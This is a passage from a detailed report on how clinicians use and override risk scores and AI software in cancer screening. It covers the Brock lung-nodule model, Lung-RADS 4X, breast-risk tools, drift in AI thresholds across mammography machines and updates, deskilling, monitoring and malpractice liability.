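ERICA should provide much better evidence. The researchers randomly assigned whole practices to use eRATs for six cancers (lung, bowel, bladder, kidney, ovarian, and oesophageal or stomach cancer) or to carry on as usual. The tools were in use from April 2022 to March 2024. The main outcome is the share of these cancers that doctors diagnose at stage 1 or 2, when a cure is more likely. That share was about 35% nationally in 2018, and Hamilton and colleagues designed the trial to detect an improvement of 4.8 percentage points.

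The ERICA researchers calculated that they needed 478 practices and planned to recruit 530 in case some dropped out. According to *ERICA Study Powerpoint*, a presentation on the website of the software platform Skyline, 477 took part.

The trial has ended, but its main results don't appear to have been published as of October 2026. Its entry in the ISRCTN trial registry, *Electronic Risk Assessment for Cancer for Patients in General Practice* (2019), gives December 2025 as the intended publication date.

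If ERICA finds no benefit, the reason may be hard to identify. The scores might be too inaccurate, GPs might dismiss them, or the cancers might already be advanced by the time they cause symptoms that a GP would code. Low use would also dilute any effect. A practice could join if at least half of its GPs agreed to use the tools. If only half of the patients saw one of those GPs, these patients would need an improvement of nearly 10 points for the overall improvement to reach 4.8 points. Hamilton and colleagues accept that a much smaller improvement would be worthwhile, but say that detecting it would take an impossibly large trial.

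## Scores that decide follow-up: lung nodules and future breast cancer risk

Clinicians use some scores to decide when a person should have the next test, rather than whether to recall them now. In lung screening, a low-dose CT scan often shows nodules, small spots that are usually harmless. Doctors can't biopsy them all, so they rescan most of them later to check for growth. If doctors choose the wrong interval, they will usually diagnose a cancer late rather than miss it, because another scan is already planned.

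### The Brock model

The Brock model, also called PanCan, estimates the probability that a nodule on a first screening CT is or will become cancer. *Advances in modelling the risk of benign and malignant lung nodules* reports that the model's developers used 7,008 nodules from 1,871 Canadian screening participants, about 5.5% of whom had lung cancer. All the participants were current or former smokers aged 50 to 75.

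The model has nine inputs. Four describe the person: age, sex, family history of lung cancer, and emphysema. The other five are the nodule's size, its type (solid, part-solid or hazy "ground-glass"), whether it is in an upper lobe, whether its edge is spiky (spiculated), and how many nodules the scan shows. The model weights these, adds them up to a total *s*, and converts the total into a probability:

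p = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−s</sup>).

*Evaluation of an artificial intelligence generated Brock score to determine malignancy risk* gives the example of a 70-year-old woman with emphysema and a family history of lung cancer. If she has a single 8 mm ground-glass nodule with a smooth edge outside the upper lobes, her risk is 6%. If the nodule is 13 mm, part-solid, spiculated and in an upper lobe, her risk is 62%. The differences in the nodule alone multiply her odds of cancer by about 26.

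Several inputs are a radiologist's judgements, so a radiologist who thinks a score is too low could look again at a doubtful edge, call it spiculated and get a higher score. That would have the effect of an override, but an audit comparing scores with decisions would count it as agreement.

### From a percentage to a date

Australia's national lung screening programme uses the Brock score to decide the next step after a first scan (McCusker, Ellis and colleagues, 2026, *Rationale for the Nodule Management Protocol of the Australian National Lung Cancer Screening Program*). The last column shows early results from the International Lung Screening Trial (ILST), which used similar bands to manage 4,494 people.

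| Brock risk | Next step in Australia | Cancer within two years in ILST |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1.5% | CT after 24 months | 8 of 3,381 (0.2%) |
| 1.5% to under 6% | CT after 12 months | 10 of 621 (1.6%) |
| 6% to under 10% | CT after 6 months | 8% for everyone from 6% to under 30% |
| 10% to under 30% | CT after 3 months | (included in the row above) |
| 30% or more | Referral to a lung specialist | 58 of 125 (46%) |

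The score sorted people well, and three-quarters of them could safely wait two years. The 125 people in the last row include some whom a radiologist referred because a finding looked suspicious, whatever the score. ILST's early figures don't separate these people from those referred because of their score, so they can't show how often radiologists escalated or how many of those escalations found cancer.

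The Australian protocol also has a separate top category for nodules with other features suspicious for cancer, which lead to referral whatever the score. It also lists nodules for which radiologists shouldn't use the model. For example, fat or certain patterns of calcium mark a nodule as benign, while nodules in the airways and unusual cysts follow separate rules. In all these cases, the programme has decided in advance that specific findings should override the score. Radiologists also shouldn't use the model if an earlier CT is available, because growth isn't one of the model's inputs.

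Overriding the interval out of caution can backfire, because small cancers may grow too slowly for an early repeat scan to show any change. McCusker and colleagues cite a series of 76 screen-detected lung cancers in which only 7% had grown measurably after three months. A doctor who moves a small nodule's scan from twelve months to three may therefore get a reassuring result that means very little. The programme reserves three-month scans for risks of 10% or more partly because nodules with that much risk are very unlikely to measure less than 8 mm.

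### Category 4X, a written rule for escalation

Radiologists in the United States report lung screening CTs with Lung-RADS, an American College of Radiology scheme based mainly on a nodule's size, type and growth. Under *Lung-RADS 2022*, a solid nodule of 6 to under 8 mm on a first scan is category 3 and leads to another CT after six months. A solid nodule of 8 to under 15 mm on that scan is category 4A and leads to another CT after three months. One of 15 mm or more is category 4B and leads to further tests, which may include a biopsy.

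A radiologist may raise any category 3 or 4 nodule to 4X if other findings make cancer more likely. The chart's examples are spiculation, enlarged lymph nodes, obvious spread of cancer, and a ground-glass nodule that doubles in size within a year. The ACR expects fewer than 1% of examinations to be categorized as 4X.

When a nodule moves from category 3 to 4X, the person gets tests immediately instead of waiting six months. A move from 4B to 4X changes little, because people in 4B are already due for those tests.

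Three studies show how often radiologists use the category and how many of the nodules are malignant. Liao, Tye and colleagues (2026), in *Lung Cancer Diagnosis Rates in Early Detection Programs in the Mississippi Delta*, followed people screened by a community health system in the American South for up to three years. *Characterizing Lung-RADS category 4 lesions in a university lung cancer screening program* (2023) reviewed four years of examinations at one centre. Chung, Jacobs and colleagues (2017), in *Lung-RADS Category 4X*, asked six experienced chest radiologists to decide independently which of 374 subsolid (part-solid or ground-glass) nodules from an American trial they would upgrade.

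| Study | Use of 4X | Cancer in 4X | Cancer in 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liao and colleagues | 179 of 15,754 people (1.1%) | 69.6% | 36.3% |
| *Characterizing Lung-RADS category 4 lesions in a university lung cancer screening program* | 31 nodules in 4,819 examinations (0.6%) | 71.0% | 20.2% |
| Chung and colleagues | 15–24% of 374 subsolid nodules | 46–57% | 23% |

When radiologists escalate a nodule, it turns out to be malignant about half the time or more, a far higher rate than for any form of recall in breast screening. Some of these cancers are easy to suspect because they have visibly spread. Chung and colleagues' experiment is better evidence of radiologists' judgement because it shows how the size rules alone would have classified the same nodules. Without upgrades, 9% of the category 3 nodules and 19% of the 4A nodules were malignant.

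The radiologists in the experiment also upgraded some benign nodules, on average 7% of those in category 3, 7% in 4A and 19% in 4B. Most of the errors in 4B would have made little practical difference, since those people were due for tests anyway. About 27% of the wrongly upgraded nodules later disappeared without treatment, so a short-term repeat scan could have spared some people a biopsy.

The six radiologists often disagreed about which nodules to upgrade. Their kappa, a measure that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, averaged 0.535. *Lung cancer screening with low-dose CT*, a recommendation from the European Society of Thoracic Imaging, suggests that one reason may be that the category has no illustrated atlas. It also calls Lung-RADS the only guideline that lets radiologists upgrade a nodule based on its appearance, though Australia's top category now allows something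 similar.

An average yield of 70% may even mean that radiologists escalate too rarely. At the university centre, among nodules left in 4A or 4B, those with additional suspicious features had about three times the odds of being malignant, after adjusting for category. Some of these might have been good candidates for 4X, even if well under 70% of the nodules added this way were malignant.

Radiologists also depart from Lung-RADS in ways that no written rule covers. Hammer and Byrne compared the categories radiologists had given 185 people on follow-up scans with the categories they would have received if the rules were applied strictly. According to ecancer's *Cancer risk in nodules detected at follow-up lung cancer screening CT* (2021), the radiologists' categories predicted cancer very well, while applying the rules strictly moved some cancers into lower categories, so at least some of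 the departures were sound. The researchers deliberately oversampled suspicious nodules, so the study can't show how often such departures occur in ordinary screening.

### Readers against the model

Van Riel, Ciompi and colleagues (2017), in *Malignancy risk estimation of pulmonary nodules in screening CTs*, compared the Brock model with 11 readers (four experienced radiologists, five trainees and two lung physicians) on 300 scans from a Danish trial. The readers scored each nodule from 0 to 100 by its appearance, without seeing the model's estimate. The table shows how well the model and the readers separated the 62 cancers from two sets of benign nodules, one chosen at random and the other roughly matched to the cancers in size.

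| AUC | Random benign nodules | Size-matched benign nodules |
|---|---|---|
| Brock model | 0.932 | 0.706 |
| Nodule size alone | 0.918 | 0.687 |
| Average of 11 readers | 0.910 | 0.819 |

The readers were clearly better than the model at telling cancers from benign nodules of similar size. When the benign nodules were chosen at random, the difference was small and could be due to chance. Nodule size accounts for nearly all of the model's accuracy, and the other eight inputs add only 0.01 to 0.02 to the AUC.

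This is one of the less common cases in which clinicians beat a formula, most likely because the readers could see whether a nodule distorted the lung around it or pulled on the lung's lining. These signs were much more common in cancers, and the model doesn't use them. A radiologist therefore has better grounds to depart from a Brock score for a large nodule than for a tiny one. However, the readers worked without the score, so the experiment can't show whether they would have kept this advantage with a percentage on the screen or lost it, as many mammogram readers did when the advice was wrong.

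Low Brock scores do miss cancers. *Lung Cancer Risk Prediction in Patients with Persistent Pulmonary Nodules* retrospectively studied 130 people whose nodules had persisted across scans before they were diagnosed with lung cancer, and found that 51 of them (39%) had a Brock risk below 10%. Many of the low-scoring nodules were small or lacked a spiculated edge. The result is less serious than it sounds, partly because all 130 people had cancer, so the study doesn't show how many healthy people have similar scores. The researchers also calculated the risk from a second scan, and the Australian protocol says not to use the model that way. In Australia, a risk just below 10% would have led to another scan within six months, not a discharge.

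### When software supplies the inputs

Software can now find and measure nodules, which reduces the work radiologists must do to calculate a Brock score. The 2026 evaluation of an automated score found that it performed somewhat worse than the standard version, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The software found many more nodules than the trial's original readers had reported, which the researchers think made the automated score more sensitive but less specific at every threshold.

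A radiologist should therefore check an automated score's inputs as well as the result. If the software has counted a blood vessel as a nodule, for example, the radiologist can correct the count and recalculate the score. This correction is easier to justify and record than a general feeling that a score of 12% is too high.

Outside screening, the model is used on people unlike those in its original data. Liao and colleagues also followed 24,858 people whose nodules were found on scans done for other reasons, and 41% of them had never smoked. *Potential added value of an AI software with prediction of malignancy* applied the model to 81 such nodules. At a 5% threshold, the model flagged 10 of the 11 known cancers, but also 12 of the 34 known benign nodules. The status of the other 36 was still undetermined, so the model's true accuracy is quite uncertain.

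These studies measure how well a score predicts cancer, not what doctors do with it. Follow-up rates give some indirect evidence of what doctors do. *Updates in Lung Cancer Screening* cites an American study in which 42.6% of people with a positive lung screen got the recommended follow-up. The share rose from 30% in category 3 to 68% in 4B and 4X. Some doctors may have decided that a nodule didn't need the recommended test, but people also miss appointments or can't get them, so the other 57.4% is not an override rate.

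### A risk score for a normal mammogram

A radiologist who doubts a Brock score can look at the nodule, but has nothing comparable to look at when doubting a score for future breast cancer risk, because those models score mammograms on which the radiologist has found no cancer.

Developers train such a model on old mammograms from women who had no known cancer at the time. They label each mammogram by whether the woman later developed the disease, and the model learns patterns that were more common in the images of women who did. Mirai, a research model from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, estimates the risk for each of the next five years. It adds to the risk with each year, so the five-year risk is never lower than the one-year risk.

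Clairity Breast gives the risk of developing breast cancer within five years as a single percentage. The US regulator, the FDA (2025), authorised it on 30 May 2025 under the name Allix5, creating a new class of device for predicting future breast cancer. Under the order, doctors should consider the result only after the radiologist has finished reading the mammogram, and it should not guide that reading. In MASAI, by contrast, the researchers wanted the score to influence how radiologists looked at the image.

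The order also says that the score must not be the sole basis for a decision, and lists overreliance among the risks. A falsely high score could lead to needless scans or preventive treatment, and a falsely low one could keep a woman from getting scans or treatment she needs. Patients may also mistake a low risk for no risk and skip ordinary screening.

The FDA requires developers to validate their software on data they did not use for training. They must test calibration as well as ranking, and report both for different demographic groups and types of imaging equipment. The order gives no accuracy figures, so it shows that the FDA was satisfied but not how good the predictions are.

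A doctor can still have good reasons to override such a score, but those reasons have to come from outside the image. A woman with a score of 1% may carry a genetic mutation that greatly raises her risk, and one with a high score may have had a clear MRI last month. The FDA requires a label warning to consider other clinical information, but gives no formula for combining it with the score. As with the GPs' cancer prompts, doctors will learn little from experience, because most women with a high score will still be free of breast cancer after five years.

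AuntMinnie's *First Clairity Breast cancer risk score given at BIDMC* reports that Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston has issued its first Clairity Breast score, and that patients at one of its sites can request one when they come for a mammogram.

### ScreenTrustMRI

The Swedish trial ScreenTrustMRI tests whether a score can pick out women who would benefit from an MRI after a normal mammogram. Salim, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*, used their own software, AISmartDensity, which averages three models:

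- One estimates the risk of breast cancer over the next five years.
- One estimates how likely it is that dense tissue is hiding a tumour.
- One looks for signs of cancer that is already there, partly with Lunit's commercial software.

The software scored the mammograms of 59,354 women at Karolinska University Hospital in Stockholm. Of the women radiologists had not recalled, 4,103 were eligible because they had a "very high" score. An error left out 282 of them, so 3,821 were invited, and 1,315 (34%) agreed to take part. The researchers randomly assigned 663 of these women to MRI, and 559 had the scan.

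The MRI found cancer in 36 women, and 31 of the cancers were wholly or partly invasive. The detection rate was 64 cancers per 1,000 scans, compared with 16.5 in the Dutch trial DENSE, which selected women with extremely dense breasts. The gap is large, but "four times as efficient" is a rough estimate because the two trials studied different populations.

The score triggered the invitation, and no clinician decided which of these women should be offered an MRI. Two-thirds of the women invited chose not to join. Some may have been unwilling to enter a trial that might not give them the scan, so uptake in a routine service could be higher.

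The benefit depends considerably on uptake. Salim and colleagues estimate that offering MRI to the top 6.9% could find 63% of the cancers that would otherwise appear in the whole screened population before or at the next round. This assumes that every selected woman has the scan. If only 34% did, the share would be about 21%. The estimate also assumes that every cancer found by MRI would otherwise have come to light within about two years, which is unlikely.

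Some of the tumours were probably visible on the mammogram. Salim and colleagues write that a few images show subtle suspicious signs in hindsight, and they plan to have radiologists reread them. They also suggest that a service could ask radiologists to recheck every mammogram with a very high score, which might reduce the number of MRIs. The score would then act as a safety net, as in PRAIM and GEMINI, and radiologists would again have a finding to accept or dismiss.

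The score can also conflict with existing advice. The European Society of Breast Imaging recommends MRI at least every four years for women aged 50 to 70 with extremely dense breasts. In Stockholm, only 682 of the 5,515 women with extremely dense breasts (12%) had a very high score. A doctor who followed the score alone would not offer MRI to the other 88%, but following the density rule instead would miss most of the women with very high scores. The lower yield in DENSE favours the score, but the density rule has better evidence of benefit. Interval cancers were about half as common among women invited for MRI in DENSE as among those not invited. *AI image analysis as the basis for risk-stratified screening* cites a reduction of more than 80% among women who had the scan, but women who accept an invitation may differ from those who decline, so half is the safer figure.

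ScreenTrustMRI's main outcome is the number of advanced cancers, including interval cancers, in the MRI and control groups within 27 months. The 2024 report covers only the cancers that MRI found. It shows that the score identifies women with undetected cancer, but it does not yet show that those women have better outcomes as a result.

### What primary care clinicians want from a score

In the United States, primary care clinicians often have to discuss the next screening test with the patient. In *Primary care provider preferences regarding artificial intelligence in point-of-care cancer screening*, Ahluwalia, Schapira and colleagues (2025) asked these clinicians what information an AI tool should provide. The choices were a recommended time to the next screen, the probability of cancer within five years, a "screen now" message, or a list of suspicious findings.

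A recommended interval was the most popular choice for all three cancers in the survey. It was preferred by 52% of respondents for bowel cancer, but only 39% for breast cancer and 37% for lung cancer. Respondents also preferred to get the result as an alert in the patient's electronic record rather than through a phone app or a colleague.

Only 99 of 733 clinicians (14%) gave usable answers, and most worked for one health system in the Northeast. Those who answered may be unusually interested in AI or worried about it. The survey also recorded what clinicians said they wanted, which may not match what they would do. GPs in the English vignette experiments often said they trusted a score that then had little effect on their referrals.

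Clairity Breast produces a five-year probability of breast cancer but, according to the FDA's order, isn't intended to recommend care. Someone else has to decide what percentage justifies an MRI or an earlier mammogram. Australia's lung screening programme made the equivalent decision centrally by setting a follow-up interval for each band of Brock scores. Without such a rule for breast cancer, doctors may respond differently to the same percentage, as GPs do when they decide on referrals.

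## Safety over time: changing software, changing habits and monitoring

A workflow that was safe when a programme introduced it can become unsafe even if nobody changes the rule. For example, the rule might send every mammogram with a score of 23 or more to a consensus meeting. But what a score of 23 means depends on the X-ray machine, the software version and the women who attend, and the score's effect depends on how readers respond to it.

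### One threshold on three machines

*AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant and colleagues, 2026) tested the commercial product ProFound AI on 22,673 mammograms from six screening sites in the Swiss canton of St. Gallen. The software scores each mammogram from 0 to 100. The sites used three models of mammography machine, and the median score was 10 on the Siemens model, 8 on the GE model and 3 on the Philips model. Differences in the women's age, breast density and screening history did not explain the gap.

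The researchers looked for the threshold with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity, first for all machines together, then for each separately. The missed cancers in the table are ones radiologists had found at screening.

| Machine | Flagged at a threshold of 23 | Cancers missed | Machine's own threshold | Flagged | Cancers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 23.5% | 2 of 62 | 37 | 12.9% | 4 of 62 |
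| GE | 22.7% | 2 of 20 | 30 | 17.2% | 2 of 20 |
| Philips | 5.0% | 12 of 33 | 16 | 8.4% | 8 of 33 |
| All | 18.6% | 16 of 115 | | 12.7% | 14 of 115 |

If these figures held elsewhere, a site that replaced its Siemens machine with the Philips model and kept the threshold at 23 would get almost four-fifths fewer flags. Staff might welcome the lighter workload before anyone noticed that the software now missed a third of the cancers. The opposite swap would be obvious within days, because the number of flags would rise nearly fivefold.

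Separate thresholds cut the total number of flags by about a third but caught only two more cancers. On the Philips machine, the software still missed about a quarter of the cancers. Blum and colleagues conclude that a programme may have to stop using software on a particular machine. They suspect the developer had trained the software on too few Philips images. The product's licence covered all three machines, and neither the programme nor its radiologists had known about the difference.

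The numbers of cancers are small. The researchers also chose and tested the thresholds on the same mammograms, which makes the separate thresholds look better than they would on new ones. Even the separate thresholds flagged twice as many women as the programme's radiologists discussed at consensus (6.3%), so a real programme would probably set them higher and miss more cancers.

### Updates and a changing population

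Scores can also shift when the machine stays the same but its software changes. De Vries, Colosimo and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance*, used separate thresholds for different versions of the mammography machines' own software. With these thresholds, the AI would have recalled 277 of 303 screen-detected cancers and 47 of 138 interval cancers. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (2026) covered 498 machines, most of those in the UK programme, and found that image processing, settings and radiation dose varied between sites. Software versions also varied over time. The audit didn't run AI on the images, so it can't show how much this variation affects scores.

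*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that the developers of Google's system set its threshold on mammograms from 2016, then ran the system in the background at two London services in 2023. It would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, well above the target, and the team reset the threshold after about two weeks. The system still ranked mammograms as accurately as before, with an AUC of 0.98, so a programme that checked only the AUC would have missed the problem.

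Updating the AI can also change its scores. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) scored 117,709 Norwegian examinations with two versions of Transpara, 1.7 (the version used in MASAI) and 2.1. The newer version performed better overall. It scored 689 of the 737 screen-detected cancers as 10, compared with 642 for the older version, while the share of all examinations scoring 10 rose only from 10.1% to 10.7%.

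But the scores of 11 screen-detected cancers dropped below 10, and both radiologists had rated 3 of those cancers as suspicious. Among the 200 interval cancers, 23 rose to a score of 10 and 24 fell below it. Under MASAI's rules, the update would therefore remove the second reader for some women with cancer but add one for many more. This update was beneficial on balance, but a programme can't assume the next one will be.

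The override rate can also change because different women attend, even if readers' habits stay the same. In the Google study, the first reader wanted to recall 11.8% of women at their first screen, while the software would have recalled 7.1%. At later screens, the software would have recalled more women than the readers did. If a programme lowers its starting age and so gets more first-time attenders, readers will probably recall more women whom the software has passed as normal.

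### When radiologists stop disagreeing

The best long-term record of such habits comes from outside cancer. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) covers 117,063 scans that 389 radiologists read at an American hospital system between 2012 and 2024. The scans were for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. From 2019, the hospital system introduced software that marks each scan as positive or negative, moves positive ones up the reading list and shows the suspicious area.

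Radiologists rejected nearly 30% of the software's positive findings in the first year and about 12% by the second, after which the rate roughly levelled off. They diagnosed a clot despite a negative result in only 2–3% of cases throughout.

Radiologists may have learned from later results that the flags were usually right, or they may have stopped checking them carefully. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues consider both possibilities and add a third, that hospitals reward agreement with the software and fear of liability encourages it. Radiologists who learned should reject fewer correct flags but keep rejecting the wrong ones, while those who grew complacent should reject fewer of both. Telling these apart requires knowing which flags were correct, and the study has that information for very few patients. Among the 26 patients who had another scan within 30 days of a rejected flag, radiologist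 and software agreed on a clot in 31% and on no clot in 65%, but clots can form or dissolve within a month.

The overall diagnosis rate doesn't settle the question either. The software flagged about 11% of scans, so an 18-percentage-point rise in the share of flags accepted should have raised the share of scans diagnosed with a clot by nearly 2 points, whether the flags were right or wrong. That share rose only from 10.1% before the rollout to 10.3% after it. Something else probably changed too, such as the patients or the flags. Emergency departments' share of the scans rose from 56% to 75%, the sites adopted the software at different times, and its interface improved during that time.

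Individual radiologists also differed widely from the average. By the fifth year, the median radiologist rejected no positive findings, while those at the 95th percentile rejected about half, up from a low of 30% in the second year. Radiologists who opened the software's evidence more often did not consistently accept more of its findings. Those who looked at the highlighted image for 8% of alerts and those who looked for 45% both accepted about 81% of positive findings, compared with 91% for a group in between.

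Radiologists have less chance to learn in breast screening. About one in ten scans in the embolism study showed a clot, whereas about 6 in 1,000 screening mammograms lead to a cancer diagnosis, and it may take years to discover that a flag was wrongly dismissed. In MASAI, the share of women with scores in the top 1% whom radiologists recalled hardly changed over 20 months. Trusting a low score would be the more worrying habit in screening, but the embolism study provides little evidence about it because radiologists rarely contradicted negative results even at the start.

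### Does unaided skill decline?

Clinicians who come to depend on software may do worse when it fails or isn't available. The main evidence is from colonoscopy, where software marks possible polyps on the live video. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies that Polish doctors performed without AI before and after their centres introduced it. The doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of these colonoscopies before and 22.4% after. HMP Global Learning Network gives the 95% confidence interval for the drop as 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

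Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, treats this as a signal, not proof, from a single before-and-after study of 19 doctors and 1,443 unassisted procedures. Workload is one rival explanation. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), points out that colonoscopies rose from 795 before the software arrived to 1,382 afterwards, and busier doctors may find fewer growths.

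A later Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using the software. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before | With software | After its removal |
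|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjusting for which doctor did each colonoscopy, the researchers found that the inexperienced group's odds of finding a polyp were about the same after the software's removal as before it (odds ratio 1.03, 95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34). They did not adjust for the patients being older in the last phase, so a small loss of skill could have gone undetected. Among the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp afterwards were 0.93 times the earlier odds (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). A drop as large as the one in the Polish study, where the odds ratio was 0.69, is therefore unlikely in this group, though the two studies counted different growths.

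Both studies could be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any decline may fade once doctors stop using the software. If so, the Polish doctors had fallen into a habit of waiting for the software's marks rather than losing the ability to see polyps.

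The MASAI breast screening trial incidentally shows how detection without software changed over time, because its radiologists read some mammograms with software and others without it throughout the trial. Detection in the control group, where they read without software, was 5.1 per 1,000 women at the interim analysis and 5.0 in the full trial. These rates show no sign of a large decline in unaided detection, but the trial enrolled women for less than two years, and radiologists who had trained with software from the start might perform differently.

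### What to record

A programme can tell these causes apart only if it keeps the right data for every examination:

- The exact score, the threshold in force, and the versions of both the AI and the mammography machine's software.
- Each reader's judgement before seeing the score, where the workflow allows it.
- The final decision, and a reason for any override, chosen from a short list. GEMINI's categories, such as "no change since earlier images", would do.

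Where readers see the score from the start, the programme could hide it for a small random sample of examinations and give those ordinary double reading. Comparing recall rates with and without the score visible, at each score level, would show how much the score influences readers. Tracking the difference over time would show whether that influence is growing.

The programme could then report dismissals and escalations separately for each reader, machine and group of women, such as first-time attenders and those with earlier surgery. Reports on individual readers can show who accepts or dismisses nearly everything, but not whose decisions are correct. In PRAIM, 119 radiologists dismissed 1,156 alerts, or about ten each. At the rough rate of 2.3% used earlier, only one interval cancer would follow a dismissal for every four or five radiologists, so a programme has to combine data across readers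 and years to judge the dismissals.

Software updates need testing before they go live. Paola Clauser of the Medical University of Vienna, quoted by Hall, recommends that each institution regularly check its AI on a separate set of local cases, because even experienced radiologists may overlook a change after an update. These checks matter because readers in Taib's experiment found far fewer of the cancers that the software had missed.

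The set of stored images has to be large. In Larsen and colleagues' comparison, 69 of the 737 screen-detected cancers (9%) crossed the threshold in either direction. At that rate, about nine would cross in a set of 100 cancers, and a split of six losses to three gains could easily be chance. Stored images also can't be used to measure the effect of a new mammography machine, because they come from the old one. To measure that effect, the programme needs to run the AI silently on the new machine's first few thousand mammograms, as Google's team did in London.

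### What shows up in weeks and what takes years

The table shows roughly how long a programme screening 1,000 women a week would need to detect various changes. The calculations assume that the programme knows its normal rates exactly and wants an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. The number of alerts comes from PRAIM.

| What changes | Women needed | Time |
|---|---|---|
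| Flagged share doubles from 5% to 10% | about 200 | days |
| Readers reject 30% of displayed alerts instead of 50% | about 5,500 | 5–6 weeks |
| Cancers found at screening fall from 6 to 4.5 per 1,000 | about 19,000 | 4–5 months |
| Interval cancers rise by a quarter, from 1.8 per 1,000 | about 75,000 | 17 months of screening, plus two years of follow-up |

Real programmes will need longer to detect drift. Recall by Google's system varied a great deal from week to week in London, which the researchers say makes drift hard to spot. A programme that tests its figures every week will also raise some false alarms.

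The interval cancer rate is the slowest measure, but it matters most for automation bias at low scores, because the scores and the number of flags stay the same when a reader stops looking carefully at low-scoring mammograms. The software may be out of date by the time interval cancers reveal the problem. MASAI's interval-cancer result came out in January 2026, more than a year after version 2.1 of Transpara became available to clinics in December 2024.

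A programme therefore has to act on early signs, and should decide beforehand which ones would make it stop. It could suspend the score on any machine whose flagged share leaves its normal range, and refuse an update that loses more of the reference cancers than an agreed margin allows. Moving the threshold until the flagged share returns to normal isn't enough, because the Philips machine in St. Gallen would still have had too many missed cancers.

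To stop using the software, a programme also needs a reading method to fall back on, which for most European programmes is double reading without a score. A service may be unable to resume double reading at short notice if it has used software to cut its readings by 44%, as MASAI did, and has since let radiologists go or moved them to other work.

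## Who answers for the decision: law, liability and records

Suppose a mammogram scores in the top 1%, the radiologist dismisses the score, and a year later the woman finds a lump that turns out to be cancer. Or suppose the score is low, the radiologist agrees, and a later review of the images shows an obvious tumour. In either case, the woman could make claims against three parties.

| Who might answer | High score dismissed | Low score followed |
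|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | Passed a visible abnormality without good reason | Missed a tumour that a competent reader would have seen |
| Hospital or programme | Is liable for its staff; gave them too little time or no earlier images | Is liable for its staff; removed the second reader without enough evidence |
| Manufacturer | Very little, unless its marks or instructions misled the reader | Sold a defective product, for instance one that fails on a certain machine |

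### The dismissed high score

Missing a cancer is not in itself negligent. English courts ask whether a responsible body of radiologists would have done the same, and whether their view is logically defensible. In the United States, expert witnesses describe the standard of care and a jury often decides whether the radiologist met it. The patient must also show that the mistake harmed her, which can be hard if the tumour grew slowly and a year's delay made little difference to her treatment.

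Dismissing a high score is weak evidence of negligence, because nearly all women whose high scores are dismissed are healthy. The image matters more than the score. If the software had marked a spiky mass that was absent two years earlier, the radiologist would struggle to defend the dismissal. She would have a much better defence if it had marked a lump that had looked the same for six years. The mark may also have been in the wrong place, as it often was in Warren's study.

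A decision made by a consensus meeting is harder to blame on one reader. The hospital usually answers for its employees anyway, and it may be at fault itself if, for example, it knew that alerts often failed to display.

### The low score that the radiologist followed

A low software score is a poor defence for missing a visible tumour. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* reports that radiologists had recalled 141 of the 223 women whose cancers software would have ruled out, and had missed the cancer in the other 82. A competent reader can therefore see some tumours that software scores low. The defence is stronger in cases like the 82, because a tumour that both the software and a radiologist missed may have been hard to spot.

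The programme bears more responsibility here than in the first case if it used the low score to remove the second reader. It could cite MASAI in its defence, where a similar policy found more cancers overall. That defence would be weaker if the programme copied the single reading but left out the on-screen marks, or never checked how the software performed on its own machines.

Every product misses some cancers, so a single miss doesn't make software defective, but a pattern of misses might, such as the one in St. Gallen on Philips machines, which the product's licence covered. But *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a 2020 article on the UK and Ireland, notes that courts had so far seemed reluctant to hold developers liable.

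### What a stored score changes as evidence

Most malpractice claims against radiologists already involve diagnostic errors. AuntMinnie's *Malpractice suits tied to diagnostic errors, rising costs* describes an analysis of nearly 400,000 American cases, in which 71.3% of radiology claims involved such an error, compared with 27.6% in other specialties. Payments in recent radiology cases averaged about $344,000.

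Hindsight makes such cases hard to defend. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin as saying that lay jurors find it hard to excuse a trained specialist for missing an abnormality they can see for themselves once someone has pointed it out.

A stored score is unusual evidence because the software produced it before anyone knew the outcome. It can help either side. If a clinician dismissed a high score and the patient turned out to have cancer, the patient's lawyer can show that a warning was on the screen. If the clinician missed a cancer that the software had scored low, the defence can argue that a separate analysis on the same day also found little, so the tumour was probably subtle.

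A court sees only the dismissed alerts that were followed by cancer. PRAIM's radiologists dismissed alerts for 1,156 women, of whom perhaps 27 would have an interval cancer and 1,129 would not. A lawsuit would concern one of the 27. To put the decision in proportion, the defence needs records of what happened to other women with similar scores. It also needs records of the location of the mark, the software version and the radiologist's assessment before seeing the output.

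The EU's AI Act requires the logs of high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months. An interval cancer can appear two years after the screen, and a legal claim can come later still, so a programme that keeps them only that long would often delete the evidence before anyone needed it.

### What mock jurors decide

Few court judgments show how juries treat these disagreements, partly because most malpractice cases settle in private or take years. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues therefore ran experiments with members of the public. The first, published in NEJM AI in 2025, included 1,334 American adults aged 18 to 89, according to Xi and Shroff's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (2025).

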